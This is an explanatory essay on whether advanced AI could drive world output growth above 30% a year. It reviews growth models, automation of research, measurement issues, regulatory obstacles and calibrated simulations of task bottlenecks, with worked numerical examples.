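# Explosive economic growth under advanced AI: whether it could happen, who would own the gains, and how they could be shared

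## What explosive growth means, and the economics needed to judge it

Explosive economic growth is a hypothetical expansion of the world economy by 30% or more a year, about ten times the recent rate. The idea comes from economists and forecasters who ask what would happen if artificial intelligence could do nearly all the work that people do now. Industry can make machines much faster than a population can grow, so an economy whose workers were machines might expand faster than any in history. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), judged such growth before 2100 plausible but far from certain. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review from the research institute Epoch AI, gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century,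 and warned against high confidence in that estimate.

The same change would alter who earns what. Most households live mainly on wages. If machines took over the work, the income now paid as wages would go mostly to the machines' owners, unless taxes or public ownership sent it elsewhere. It is therefore hard to study whether growth could explode without also studying who would gain from it, and both questions depend on a few economic ideas.

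### The 30% threshold

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Davidson defines explosive growth as annual GWP growth above 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu use a stricter definition, which requires GWP in some year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. If a war cut world output from 100 to 60 and output recovered to 80 the next year, growth of 33% would meet Davidson's definition, even though the world would still be poorer than before the war. To meet the stricter definition, output would have to exceed 130.

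Output doubles in about 35 years at 2% annual growth, about 23 years at 3%, and about 2.6 years at 30%. A century of growth at 2% makes an economy seven times larger, an increase that takes seven and a half years at 30%.

The world economy is growing far more slowly than this. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) projected world growth of 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. In October the Fund raised its 2026 forecast to 3.1%, still below the 3.5% growth of 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). It forecast growth of 2.3% for the United States in both 2026 and 2027, and 7% in 2026 for India, the fastest-growing major economy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast slightly higher growth in December, at 3.2% for the world and 2.5% for the United States in 2026, as reported in The Business Times' *OECD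 lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026). These forecasts already include modest gains from AI. The OECD expected AI to raise productivity by 0.2% to 0.6%, and said larger gains could lift growth above its forecast.

Quarterly growth figures swing more than annual ones. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put American growth at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. An annual rate is what a quarter's growth would come to if it continued for a full year, so output rose by about 1.1% between the two quarters. Explosive growth would require about 6.8% every quarter. The agency's first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%, so even in a rich country with good statistics, the first estimate can be off by nearly a percentage point.

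### Inputs, output and what investment can increase

Economists describe production with a production function, a formula that gives the output obtainable from any combination of inputs. A bakery's production function would give the number of loaves that a certain number of ovens and bakers can turn out in a day. For a whole economy the usual inputs are capital (machines, buildings, equipment), labour and the level of technology. One common form, which Erdil and Besiroglu use, is

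Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α)

where Y is output, L is labour, K is capital and α is a number between zero and one, which they set at 0.7. A is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of all inputs combined. If the bakery finds a better way to arrange its shifts and gets more loaves from the same ovens and the same bakers, its TFP has risen.

Capital has diminishing returns in this formula. If the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less output than the one before. Davidson gives the example of workers who are already fully occupied running the machines they have. With α at 0.7, doubling the machines raises output by only 23%, and doubling output through machines alone would take ten times as many. Saving and investment alone cannot sustain growth under these conditions. In the standard models, long-run growth comes from a growing workforce and improving technology.

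That would change if labour became an accumulable input, meaning one that people can increase by investing output. A baker can use last year's profits to buy a second oven, but not to make a second baker. Human labour was once accumulable in a looser sense. Davidson argues that higher output led to a larger population until about 1880, and that richer families began to have fewer children only later. AI labour would be accumulable in the strict sense, because a firm could get more of it by buying chips and electricity.

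Full automation means that machines can do essentially all valuable work for less than a human wage. Machines would then be the only input that mattered besides technology and natural resources. Suppose resources are plentiful and doubling every machine doubles output. Erdil and Besiroglu call the reasoning for this doubling the replication argument, the idea that a second copy of every factory should produce as much as the first. The production function then simplifies to Y = A × K, and economists call this an AK economy. For example, a farm with unlimited land is a small AK economy if its harvest depends only on how much grain the farmer sows.

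Growth in an AK economy equals the share of output invested, times A, minus the rate at which capital wears out. An economy that invests a quarter of its output, loses 5% of its capital a year to wear, and has capital worth three years of output, so that A is one third, grows at 3.3% a year. To grow at 30% with the same saving and wear, its machines would have to produce output equal to their own value in less than nine months. Whether they could depends partly on physics and engineering. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth could still accelerate if doubling the machines gave somewhat less than double the output, provided technology improved fast enough to make up the difference.

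### How income divides between workers and owners

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital. If a bakery has $1,000 left after paying for flour and power and pays $700 of it in wages, its labour share is 70%. With competitive markets, the labour share in the formula above equals α, so it stays at 70% however many machines the economy adds.

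This constancy is a special case, because the result depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which is exactly one in the formula above. The elasticity is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of machines to workers when wages rise 1% relative to the cost of machines. Capital and labour are called complements if it is below one and substitutes if it is above one. A taxi company needs one driver per car on the road however expensive drivers become, so its elasticity is close to zero, while a car park that can replace its attendant with a ticket machine has a high one.

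An economy that begins with a 70% labour share and then acquires a hundred times as many machines, with the same workers and the same technology, gives very different results at different values:

| Elasticity between capital and labour | Output, as a multiple of the start | Labour share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 70% |
| 2 | 13.7 | 19% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, labour is so scarce relative to machines that workers receive nearly all the income, and even an infinite number of machines would raise output by only 43%. At 2, machines do much of the work, output multiplies, and most of the income goes to the machines' owners. The conditions that favour very fast growth therefore also shrink the labour share. Wages can still rise as that share falls. In the bottom row, total wages rise about 2.6-fold because workers receive 19% of a far larger output.

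Economists also measure an elasticity of substitution among tasks. A restaurant that learns to cook twice as fast will serve few extra meals if its waiters cannot carry plates any faster, because cooking and serving are complements. Serving is then a weak link, an essential task that limits total output. The same business can have a high elasticity between capital and labour and a low one among tasks. A machine might replace the cook completely, making capital and labour substitutes, while customers still wait for the waiter because the tasks are complements.

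The capital share includes two kinds of income, the normal return and rent. The normal return is the minimum an investor needs to earn for the investment to be worth making. Rent, in the economists' sense, is anything above that. If a shopkeeper would have opened for a 6% return but earns 15% because hers is the only shop near the station, nine of those fifteen percentage points are rent. A tax on rent alone would still leave her enough reason to open the shop, but a tax that cut into the 6% might not. How much of the income from AI would be rent therefore matters when designing a tax.

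### Faster growth, accelerating growth and a jump

A year of 30% growth could occur in several very different futures. In the simplest, the growth rate rises from 3% to 30% and stays there. This is still exponential growth, with a shorter doubling time. After twenty years at 30%, the economy would be about 190 times its original size. Erdil and Besiroglu obtain this kind of growth from a model with no technological progress, in which investment builds AI workers and their number grows at a steady rate. If a digital worker is cheap enough relative to what it produces, that rate exceeds 30%.

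In super-exponential growth, the growth rate itself keeps rising. In the models, this usually happens because more output pays for more research, and the resulting technology raises output again. The yearly increase in output is proportional to Y^c, where Y is output and c is greater than one. If c is 2, the growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy ten times larger grows ten times faster. Starting at 3%, the growth rate takes 30 years to reach 30%, and output becomes infinite three years and four months later. Davidson lists this impossible result among the objections to such models. At the least, it means the models must stop applying before the date they give for infinite output, though they may still describe the approach to it reasonably well.

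Growth figures from the first few years would not show whether explosive growth was a one-off jump or would continue. Suppose firms automated most work within five years, output rose tenfold, and growth then fell back to 3%. Growth during the five years would average 58%, well past the threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu include such a surge, which they say may be temporary, among their three routes to explosive growth. Twenty years after the start, this economy would be about 16 times its original size, but its output would be less than a tenth of that of the economy that kept growing at 30%.

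People also sometimes equate faster technological progress with faster economic growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Davidson estimates that output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. If a hundred years of that growth arrived in a decade, output per person would rise by about 22% a year. That would be extraordinary, but still below the 30% threshold unless growth in population or other inputs added the rest. The 22% figure also assumes that inventions raise output immediately, although factories have to be built first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects progress to be uneven, and quicker in mathematics and computer science than in drug development, where experiments are slow and expensive.

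### What GDP leaves out

The threshold refers to measured output, which Erdil and Besiroglu define as the figures statistical agencies would produce under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies, with new products included and adequate sampling intervals. These conditions matter because gross domestic product (GDP), the national counterpart of GWP, depends on how statisticians combine different goods and services. They weight loaves, haircuts and computers by what buyers spend on each, so growth in real GDP is roughly the average of all sectors' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending.

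A sector that grows quickly while its prices collapse therefore counts for less and less in total growth, which depends increasingly on the sectors that remain slow and expensive. Suppose computing takes 10% of all spending, its physical output doubles every year, and its prices fall by three quarters every year, while spending on everything else stays constant. Spending on computing then halves every year. With weights from the start of each year, computing adds ten percentage points to growth in the first year, about five in the second and under three in the third, even though its physical output has risen eightfold by the end of the third year.

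New products cause a different difficulty because they have no price in the year before they exist, so statisticians cannot observe how much cheaper they have made anything. The smartphone, for example, does the work of a camera, a road map and a pocket radio. GDP includes the sale of the phone and no longer includes the cameras that people stopped buying, but it misses much of what users gained. A free service may hardly register in GDP. Real GDP can also rise when physical quantities do not. If an agency adjusts for quality and counts a chip of twice the speed as more output, real GDP rises even though the factory ships the same number of chips.

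An economy might therefore double its factories and power stations every year while measured GWP grew by less than 30%. Tracking the physical expansion would require counting energy or machines directly. World totals also depend on how countries are weighted. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) includes a separate table of its baseline forecast with countries weighted at market exchange rates. At 3% growth, such choices change the result by fractions of a percentage point. If prices and products changed beyond recognition within a few years, competent statisticians could disagree about whether growth had reached 30%.

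### Evidence about an economy nobody has seen

World output has never grown at anything like 30% a year, so all the evidence is indirect. Growth theory can show what follows from stated assumptions, such as machines replacing labour completely, but not whether those assumptions will hold. Calibrated simulations put measured numbers into the theory to produce actual growth rates, but Erdil and Besiroglu caution that this extends models beyond the range in which anyone has checked them against data. History shows that growth rates can change a great deal. In the long-run estimates Davidson cites, world growth first passed 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. But there have been few such changes to learn from, and the older figures are poor. Market prices reflect what investors expect with their own money at stake, but also their attitude to risk. Expert surveys record opinion, and Davidson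 notes that the respondents to the one he relied on did not seem to specialise in forecasting growth as far ahead as 2100. Physical calculations can put a ceiling on how fast industry could copy itself with the available energy and materials, but they cannot establish whether investors would pay for it or governments would allow it.

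## Growth theory: the conditions under which output explodes

In most models of an economy run by machines, output grows much faster once people can make more of every important input by investing. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023; revised version in the *Annual Review of Economics*, 2026) puts the best-known of these models into a common framework. It shows which assumptions lead to which kind of growth, but does not estimate how likely any outcome is. The two assumptions that matter most are how quickly machines can reproduce themselves and how hard new ideas are to find.

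### Machines that build machines

In symbols, the growth rate of an AK economy is

g = s × A − δ

where s is the saving rate (the share of output invested), A is yearly output per unit of capital, and δ is the rate of wear. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. With the illustrative values of the previous section (25% saving, an A of one third and 5% wear) growth is 3.3%. An economy could therefore automate every job and still grow no faster than the world does now.

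With the same saving and depreciation rates, 30% growth requires an A of 1.4. Higher saving would lower that requirement, but even an economy that invested half its output would need an A of 0.7. Full automation is not enough for explosive growth unless capital also reproduces quickly.

Full automation does change the effect of better technology. Today, a shortage of workers to operate machines soon limits the gains from making those machines more productive. An AK economy removes that limit, so any increase in A permanently raises the growth rate, and a steady increase in A makes growth super-exponential. The acceleration could still be slow. If A started at one third and improved by 2% a year, it would reach 1.4 after 72 years. Trammell and Korinek expect firms to direct their research towards raising A once labour no longer limits the use of machines, which would speed up the process.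 They also consider whether people who expect to be much richer later would save less and so prevent the acceleration. Under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, the saving rate cannot fall fast enough to do so.

The economist Robin Hanson modelled an early version of this transition in 2001. In his model, machines first take the jobs in which they have the greatest advantage over people, and later most jobs. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40%, roughly the rate at which computers were improving. Hanson also allowed for an input in fixed supply, such as land. In Trammell and Korinek's version of his model, landowners receive a fixed share of income, and long-run growth equals TFP growth divided by that share. If land takes 5% of income and TFP grows at 1% a year, output eventually grows at 20% a year.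 In today's economy, with capital taking a third of income and a constant population, the same TFP growth raises output by only 1.5% a year.

A scarce resource can rule out growth without limit but still allow growth many times faster than today's. The 20% is a long-run figure, though, and whether the change takes years or generations depends on how fast the machines reproduce. If they reproduce slowly, the economy in this model would need about 80 years to reach even 10% growth, starting from the illustrative values above.

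### What an AI worker would have to cost

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, how fast AI workers can multiply depends on what each one costs. The model uses the production function from the previous section, Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α) with α = 0.7, but L includes AI workers as well as human ones. Each AI worker costs c dollars in chips and electricity. The model holds technology constant, and the economy divides its investment between AI workers and ordinary capital.

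The best division puts 70% of the investment into AI workers. Output per dollar of capital is then proportional to c^(−0.7), so AI workers at a tenth of the price make each dollar of capital about five times as productive. The result is an AK economy in which the price of an AI worker determines A. Using American figures of $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, and treating wear as negligible, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30% if

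c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

To estimate c, they use the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and assume AI software can match the brain's efficiency. At the hardware prices they used, an AI worker costs about $15,000. The condition then holds at a saving rate of about 20%, ordinary for a Western country. Annual output per dollar of capital is about 1.5, close to the 1.4 in the simple AK example.

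These inputs date from 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was the leading data-centre chip, and they are not quite consistent. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that an H100 costs $30,000, uses another $30,000 of electricity, and runs for three years at 40% of a peak speed of 4 × 10^15 operations a second. That gives about 0.8 × 10^18 operations per dollar per year, but they use 2 × 10^18, which is closer to what a dollar buys over the chip's life. With the stated inputs, an AI worker costs about $37,500, and the required saving rate is 38%. Some East Asian countries have saved that much, but Western countries generally have not.

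Hardware has become cheaper since then. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a trend in which the price of a given amount of computation halves every two and a half years. If that trend has continued for the three years since 2023, the $37,500 has fallen to about $16,000, and their original conclusion holds again. The $16,000 is a projection, not a market price. A rush to build AI workers would raise chip prices, an effect their calculation leaves out.

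The table applies their formula to several prices. The last column uses a higher rate of wear because a chip that lasts three years loses about a third of its value each year.

| Cost of one AI worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth with 20% saving and no wear | Growth with 40% saving and 30% wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $0.30 | 6% | below zero |
| $37,500 | $0.79 | 16% | 2% |
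| $15,000 | $1.50 | 30% | 30% |
| $6,500 | $2.70 | 54% | 78% |

The answer depends heavily on quantities that nobody knows well. Using Carlsmith's higher estimate for the brain, 10^16 operations a second, multiplies the cost by ten, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would then be unlikely at 2023 prices. They also leave out robot bodies. An industrial robot system for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 7% with a 20% saving rate, even without wear. On the other hand, software might become more efficient than the brain, and developers can spread the cost of training their best system over as many copies as they like.

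Firms would start building artificial workers at much higher prices than these. In a model that Trammell and Korinek base on Hanson's, a robot is worth building when it earns more by replacing a worker than the same money would earn if spent on ordinary equipment. With Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the United States, a robot meets this condition at any price below about $1 million, if it wears out no faster than other capital. But at $1 million, an economy that saved 20% of its output would grow by less than 2% a year. Trammell and Korinek add that rising wages would eventually make such robots profitable even if robots never improved. Machines could therefore replace workers throughout the economy long before they were cheap enough to produce explosive growth.

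Another objection is that people might run out of uses for ever more of the same goods. When a country's population doubles, its output may double too, but each person is no better off. AI workers do not buy consumer goods, so their output counts only if humans consume or invest it. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that output could rise enormously with existing technology if everyone lived as the wealthiest residents of their country do now. They concede that explosive growth would be significantly harder to reach if AI did not also speed up research.

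### Ideas and increasing returns

Research adds a second feedback loop, because better technology makes every machine more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu describe it with two equations. Output is

Y = A × K^β

where A is now TFP, K is all capital including AI workers, and β measures the returns to capital. Doubling K doubles output if β is one and less than doubles it if β is lower. Technology improves at the rate

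growth of A = constant × I^λ / A^φ

where I is the investment in research. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra research at any one time. It is usually below one because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the ratio λ/φ is about 0.32 for the American economy. At that ratio, a doubling of research effort eventually raises technology by 25%, and a doubling of technology requires nearly nine times the research effort. Ideas have become much harder to find, yet growth can accelerate all the same if

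λ/φ + β > 1

The condition holds if doubling both capital and research more than doubles output. If β is one, the extra capital doubles output and the better technology adds another 25%, so output rises 2.5-fold. The economy can then more than double its investment in the next round, and growth speeds up. If β is 0.68, output exactly doubles and growth stays steady. If β is 0.5, output rises only 1.8-fold and growth from this source fades.

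In today's economy β is about 0.3, because machines need human workers, so the sum is 0.62, well short of one. Full automation would make labour an accumulable input, which would move β close to one. Growth would then accelerate even if ideas were as hard to find as Bloom and colleagues estimate.

The main doubt is whether β would exceed 0.68. It would not if production depended heavily on land, energy or another input that investment cannot increase. Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth has accelerated about thirtyfold since the first farming societies and has met one such obstacle, when population stopped keeping pace with output. From this they derive a roughly 40% chance of meeting another before growth accelerates another tenfold. Their own estimate is substantially lower, and they think fixed inputs are "unlikely" to block explosive growth, partly because measured returns to labour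 and capital together are well above 0.68.

Growth can accelerate slowly even past the threshold. If β is one, the sum is 1.32 and the growth rate rises in proportion to Y^0.32. An economy that started at 3% growth would then take about 94 years to reach 30%, and one that started at 10% would take about 21. Increasing returns would matter within a few decades only if cheap AI workers had already raised growth.

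Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that this loop does not require full automation. In their model, machines and people share the work in both production and research. As Trammell and Korinek present the result, growth accelerates without limit if capital's exponents in the two activities are high enough. When machines do all the research, the condition is the same as Erdil and Besiroglu's, with the capital share of income in place of β. That share would have to rise from a third to about two thirds, and further if people still did part of the research. Aghion, Jones and Jones also describe a case in which firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth can then stay steady for a long time, because output increasingly depends on the tasks only people can do.

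### Automating research first

AI developers may automate their own research well before anyone automates factories or hospitals. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and predicts that they will do most AI research and development within a few years. Whether this would cause explosive growth across the whole economy is less clear than it is for full automation.

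Trammell and Korinek analyse an economy in which machines do the research but production still needs human workers. Better technology raises output, the extra output pays for more machines, and those machines do more research. This loop produces explosive growth only if λ/φ exceeds one. Bloom and colleagues estimate the ratio at one third. At that ratio, automating research would raise the long-run rate of technological progress from a third to a half of the population growth rate, an increase of a fraction of a percentage point.

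Progress could still surge for a while. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers worldwide. That capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years. Trammell and Korinek point out that even a temporary surge could have lasting effects, because machines that can also take over production would arrive sooner.

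The ratio λ/φ may also be higher in the cases most relevant to AI. Ideas seem harder to find partly because a growing profession employs less able researchers, a problem that copying the best AI system would avoid. One estimate that corrects for this puts the ratio at about 0.6. In semiconductors, efficiency has doubled about every 18 months while the research workforce has grown only a fifth as fast, which implies a ratio near five. The ratio also appears to be above one for AI software, since the computation needed for a given capability has roughly halved each year while the number of researchers has grown more slowly. Both industry figures are calculated as if all the progress came from the industry's own research, though some of it surely came from outside. Research might also run short of information that only real economic activity can supply, such as how a new process behaves in a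 factory.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model such connections between industries directly. In their framework, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better chips allow more software experiments. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas, even if no single loop is strong enough alone. As a simplified example, suppose a 1% increase in effective AI research leads to a further 0.6% through better software, 0.3% through better chips and 0.2% through the chips that a richer economy can buy. Each loop would die out alone, but together they turn each 1% increase into a further 1.1%, so each round of improvement is larger than the last.

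In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other research produced a singularity, a date at which the model's growth becomes infinite, within six years. Weak links did not prevent it, provided that automation of further tasks advanced fast enough. The result also depends on past AI trends holding in an economy very different from the one that produced them. Still, it suggests that the rest of science would not have to be anywhere near fully automated for growth to explode.

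*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, an earlier, non-mathematical essay from the research group Forethought, gives rough odds for each loop. It puts the chance that software improvements alone would sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, against 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for the production of more chips. These odds are for progress in AI, and world output would follow only to the extent that better AI could raise production.

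In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord disputes the infinite endpoint. He starts from how long one turn of the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. If every generation of AI is ten times as capable as the last but takes six months to build, capability rises ten-billion-fold in five years and is still finite. Capability can reach infinity by a certain date only if the generation time also shrinks towards zero. Training runs and experiments take time, so Ord expects the super-exponential phase to end when developers cannot shorten the loop any further.

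He also shows that the singularity depends heavily on the choice of formula. Economists commonly assume that capability A grows by an amount proportional to A^r, so any r above one makes A infinite by a finite date. If the increase is instead proportional to A × log(A), growth still outpaces every exponential but never reaches a singularity. This weakens the six-year date as a forecast of a singularity. It weakens the case for explosive growth less, because growth of 30% a year requires only a fast feedback loop.

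### A burst of partial automation

Even partial automation could produce a one-off jump in output large enough to pass the threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu imagine that machines take over all but a fraction f of the economy's tasks and perform them in almost unlimited quantity. Workers then move to the tasks that remain. Output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution among tasks. If people still do a tenth of the tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. Ten times as many people work on each remaining task, which accounts for a factor of ten, and the abundance of everything else accounts for another ten. A hundredfold rise over ten years means average growth of 58% a year. The average stays above 30% as long as the change takes less than about 17 years.

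Less favourable assumptions give a much smaller burst. If people still do a quarter of the tasks and the elasticity σ is one third, output rises only eightfold, or 23% a year over a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu consider these values pessimistic, because published estimates of the elasticity mostly lie between 0.45 and 0.87. However, those estimates measure substitution between capital and labour in the American economy, whereas the formula uses the elasticity of substitution among tasks.

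The assumption of almost unlimited machine work is also generous. If machines could add only nine times the human effort now spent on each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American workforce. For these reasons, they consider this argument the weakest of their three.

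The burst of growth might also come late. If σ is 0.5 and machines take over another 1% of the original tasks each year, output grows by 2% in the first year and by 4% a year once half the tasks are automated. Growth passes 30% only when less than a tenth of the tasks remain. Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to answer the objection that slow automation would spread the gains over too many years. They judge it "unlikely" that slow automation will block explosive growth. Their answer works only if machines can eventually do the last few tasks, and those are the tasks about which least is known.

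### Regulation, delays and rival theories of growth

Governments could prevent much of this by law. They might restrict the largest training runs, require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or stop developers from using protected data. Erdil and Besiroglu find this objection to explosive growth more plausible than it would have been a decade earlier, because advanced AI now depends on large stocks of chips that inspectors can find.

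Erdil and Besiroglu expect such control to weaken with time. Estimates from computer vision suggest that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months, so a system that first required a vast data centre could eventually run on far less. Governments that restricted AI would also forgo an enormous increase in output and perhaps a military advantage. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore compare AI with nuclear weapons, which international agreements have restrained only imperfectly, rather than with nuclear power. They also cite England's attempt between the 1780s and the 1840s to keep its industrial techniques at home by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament repealed them. They conclude that regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth.

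The English example supports a narrower conclusion than that. England's failure to keep industrial growth for itself shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading, but not what happens when governments restrict a technology at home because they fear it. Regulation could also limit growth without stopping AI altogether. A rule that reserved a quarter of all tasks for people could limit the burst described above to an eightfold gain. Rules that stretched a hundredfold gain over 40 years would reduce average annual growth to 12%, though growth in single years could still be much higher.

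Even where the law allows investment, it takes time to become productive. A power station ordered today produces nothing for years, so it cannot help build the next one until then. Erdil and Besiroglu tested a version of their AI-worker model in which investment becomes useful only gradually, and found that this reduced growth slightly. The reduction can be larger near the threshold. In the AK example with an A of 1.4, an average delay of one year cuts growth from 30% to 23%, and a delay of three years cuts it to 18%. With a three-year delay, A would have to be almost 2.7 to restore 30% growth.

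Erdil and Besiroglu cite China as evidence that economies can expand quickly. It sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its peak. Explosive growth would require only twice that peak, and AI could help with the building. But China was catching up with richer countries and could buy or copy machines that already existed, while the world as a whole would have nobody to copy. Erdil and Besiroglu still think inputs that cannot grow quickly are "unlikely" to block explosive growth, and they include slow investment in that judgement.

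The remaining objection is that semi-endogenous growth theory, which underlies the increasing-returns argument, may be wrong. Under this theory, lasting progress requires ever more researchers because ideas become harder to find. The theory fits the broad historical record reasonably well, but some economists regard institutions such as property rights and courts as more fundamental. Erdil and Besiroglu give that view some weight without assigning it a probability.

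Trammell and Korinek describe two other theories in which automated research would not cause an explosion. In one, progress has a maximum speed because some experiments must wait for the results of others, so extra researchers eventually add nothing. In the other, firms invent only if they can profit from an invention before a better one replaces it, so nobody would pay for inventions if they came too quickly. Aghion, Jones and Jones even give an example in which automating part of research slows growth, because inventors have less time to profit from the other part.

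Both theories mainly count against the research loop. If machines also did the production, growth would accelerate even if technology improved at a constant rate, as in the AK economy with a rising A. Erdil and Besiroglu argue similarly that even if research is harder than they assume, this is "very unlikely" to block explosive growth, because enough cheap AI workers would produce such growth without any new ideas. Their argument depends on their estimate of what an AI worker costs, and they say they do not strongly endorse the conclusions of that calculation.

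## Calibrated simulations: how far bottlenecks slow the acceleration

The theory gives conditions for an explosion but no date. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford University estimate how much machines have added to American growth since 1950, then simulate the coming decades to see how soon an explosion could come in the United States. Growth accelerates in their simulations and explodes in some, but even under assumptions they regard as extreme, the explosion takes about 40 years. The delay comes from weak links, the essential tasks that machines cannot yet do.

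### A fixed list of tasks

Output in the model requires a fixed list of tasks, and new technology can only provide better ways to do them. The tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so a firm uses whichever costs less. A farm, for example, has to plough and sow. More ploughing cannot replace the sowing, but either a tractor or a labourer with a hoe can do the ploughing.

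Nobody can observe σ directly, so Jones and Tonetti infer an upper limit from the elasticity between capital and labour, which other economists have estimated many times. When wages rise, firms can rely more on the tasks that machines already do or hand whole tasks over to machines. The measured elasticity reflects both responses, but σ reflects only the first, so σ should be lower. The measured elasticity averages 0.3 in one review of the literature and falls between 0.4 and 0.7 in newer studies. A lower σ shrinks the burst of growth from partial automation described in the previous section. With σ at 0.3, automating nine tenths of all tasks raises output 27-fold instead of a hundredfold.

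Computers provide some further evidence of bottlenecks. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income paid for the use of computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper. With AI, the share would rise again if computers took over enough new tasks.

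### What unlimited software would be worth

Suppose machines could suddenly do some of the tasks in unlimited quantity. Let X be the output of those tasks and R the output of all the others. If σ is 0.5, total output Y follows from

1/Y = a/X + b/R

where a and b measure how important each group of tasks is. As X grows without limit, a/X shrinks to zero and only b/R remains. In a competitive economy, each group's share of income equals its share of the right-hand side. If the first group earned a share s of all income beforehand, b/R made up the other 1 − s. Removing a/X therefore leaves 1/Y at 1 − s times its old value, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

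For any other σ below one, the terms in the sum have the exponent (σ−1)/σ, which is still negative, so the term for the unlimited tasks still vanishes. The same steps then give

new output / old output = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Unlimited free software would therefore raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti suppose a larger change, in which machines take over all cognitive work. They put this work at half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. The table shows how much the result depends on σ.

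| Income share of the unlimited tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

*Output afterwards, as a multiple of output before.*

At an elasticity of one, the gain is infinite even for the smallest group of tasks. Jones (2026) illustrates the low values with an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute.

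Two features of the calculation keep its results small. First, the 2% covers only what software does today. AI could let software do work that now counts as accounting, law or management, so the relevant s for AI is the income share of everything it could take over. Second, the formula keeps R constant, which means that displaced workers produce nothing else. If all the displaced office workers moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the people and machines already doing them, R would rise by half and output would rise by 78% instead of 19%. The true figure would lie somewhere in between, because many of these workers would be less productive in the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti do let workers move in their simulations of the future.

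### Automation since 1950

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what fraction of tasks machines performed in each decade, which no statistical agency records. They used Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches for sources and writes reports. For each industry, they asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, and to estimate how much of each task was automated at ten-year intervals. The estimated average across tasks in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. By these estimates, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

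In this model, replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity at the moment of the switch, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. This leads to a simple formula:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × machine advantage

The machine advantage is how many percentage points a year faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. Baseline growth covers everything else, including people's improvement at their tasks. For private business between 1950 and 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline of at most −0.1% a year and a machine advantage of at least 3.6 points. Multiplying the machine advantage by the average capital share of 35% and adding the baseline gives the measured TFP growth of about 1.2% a year.

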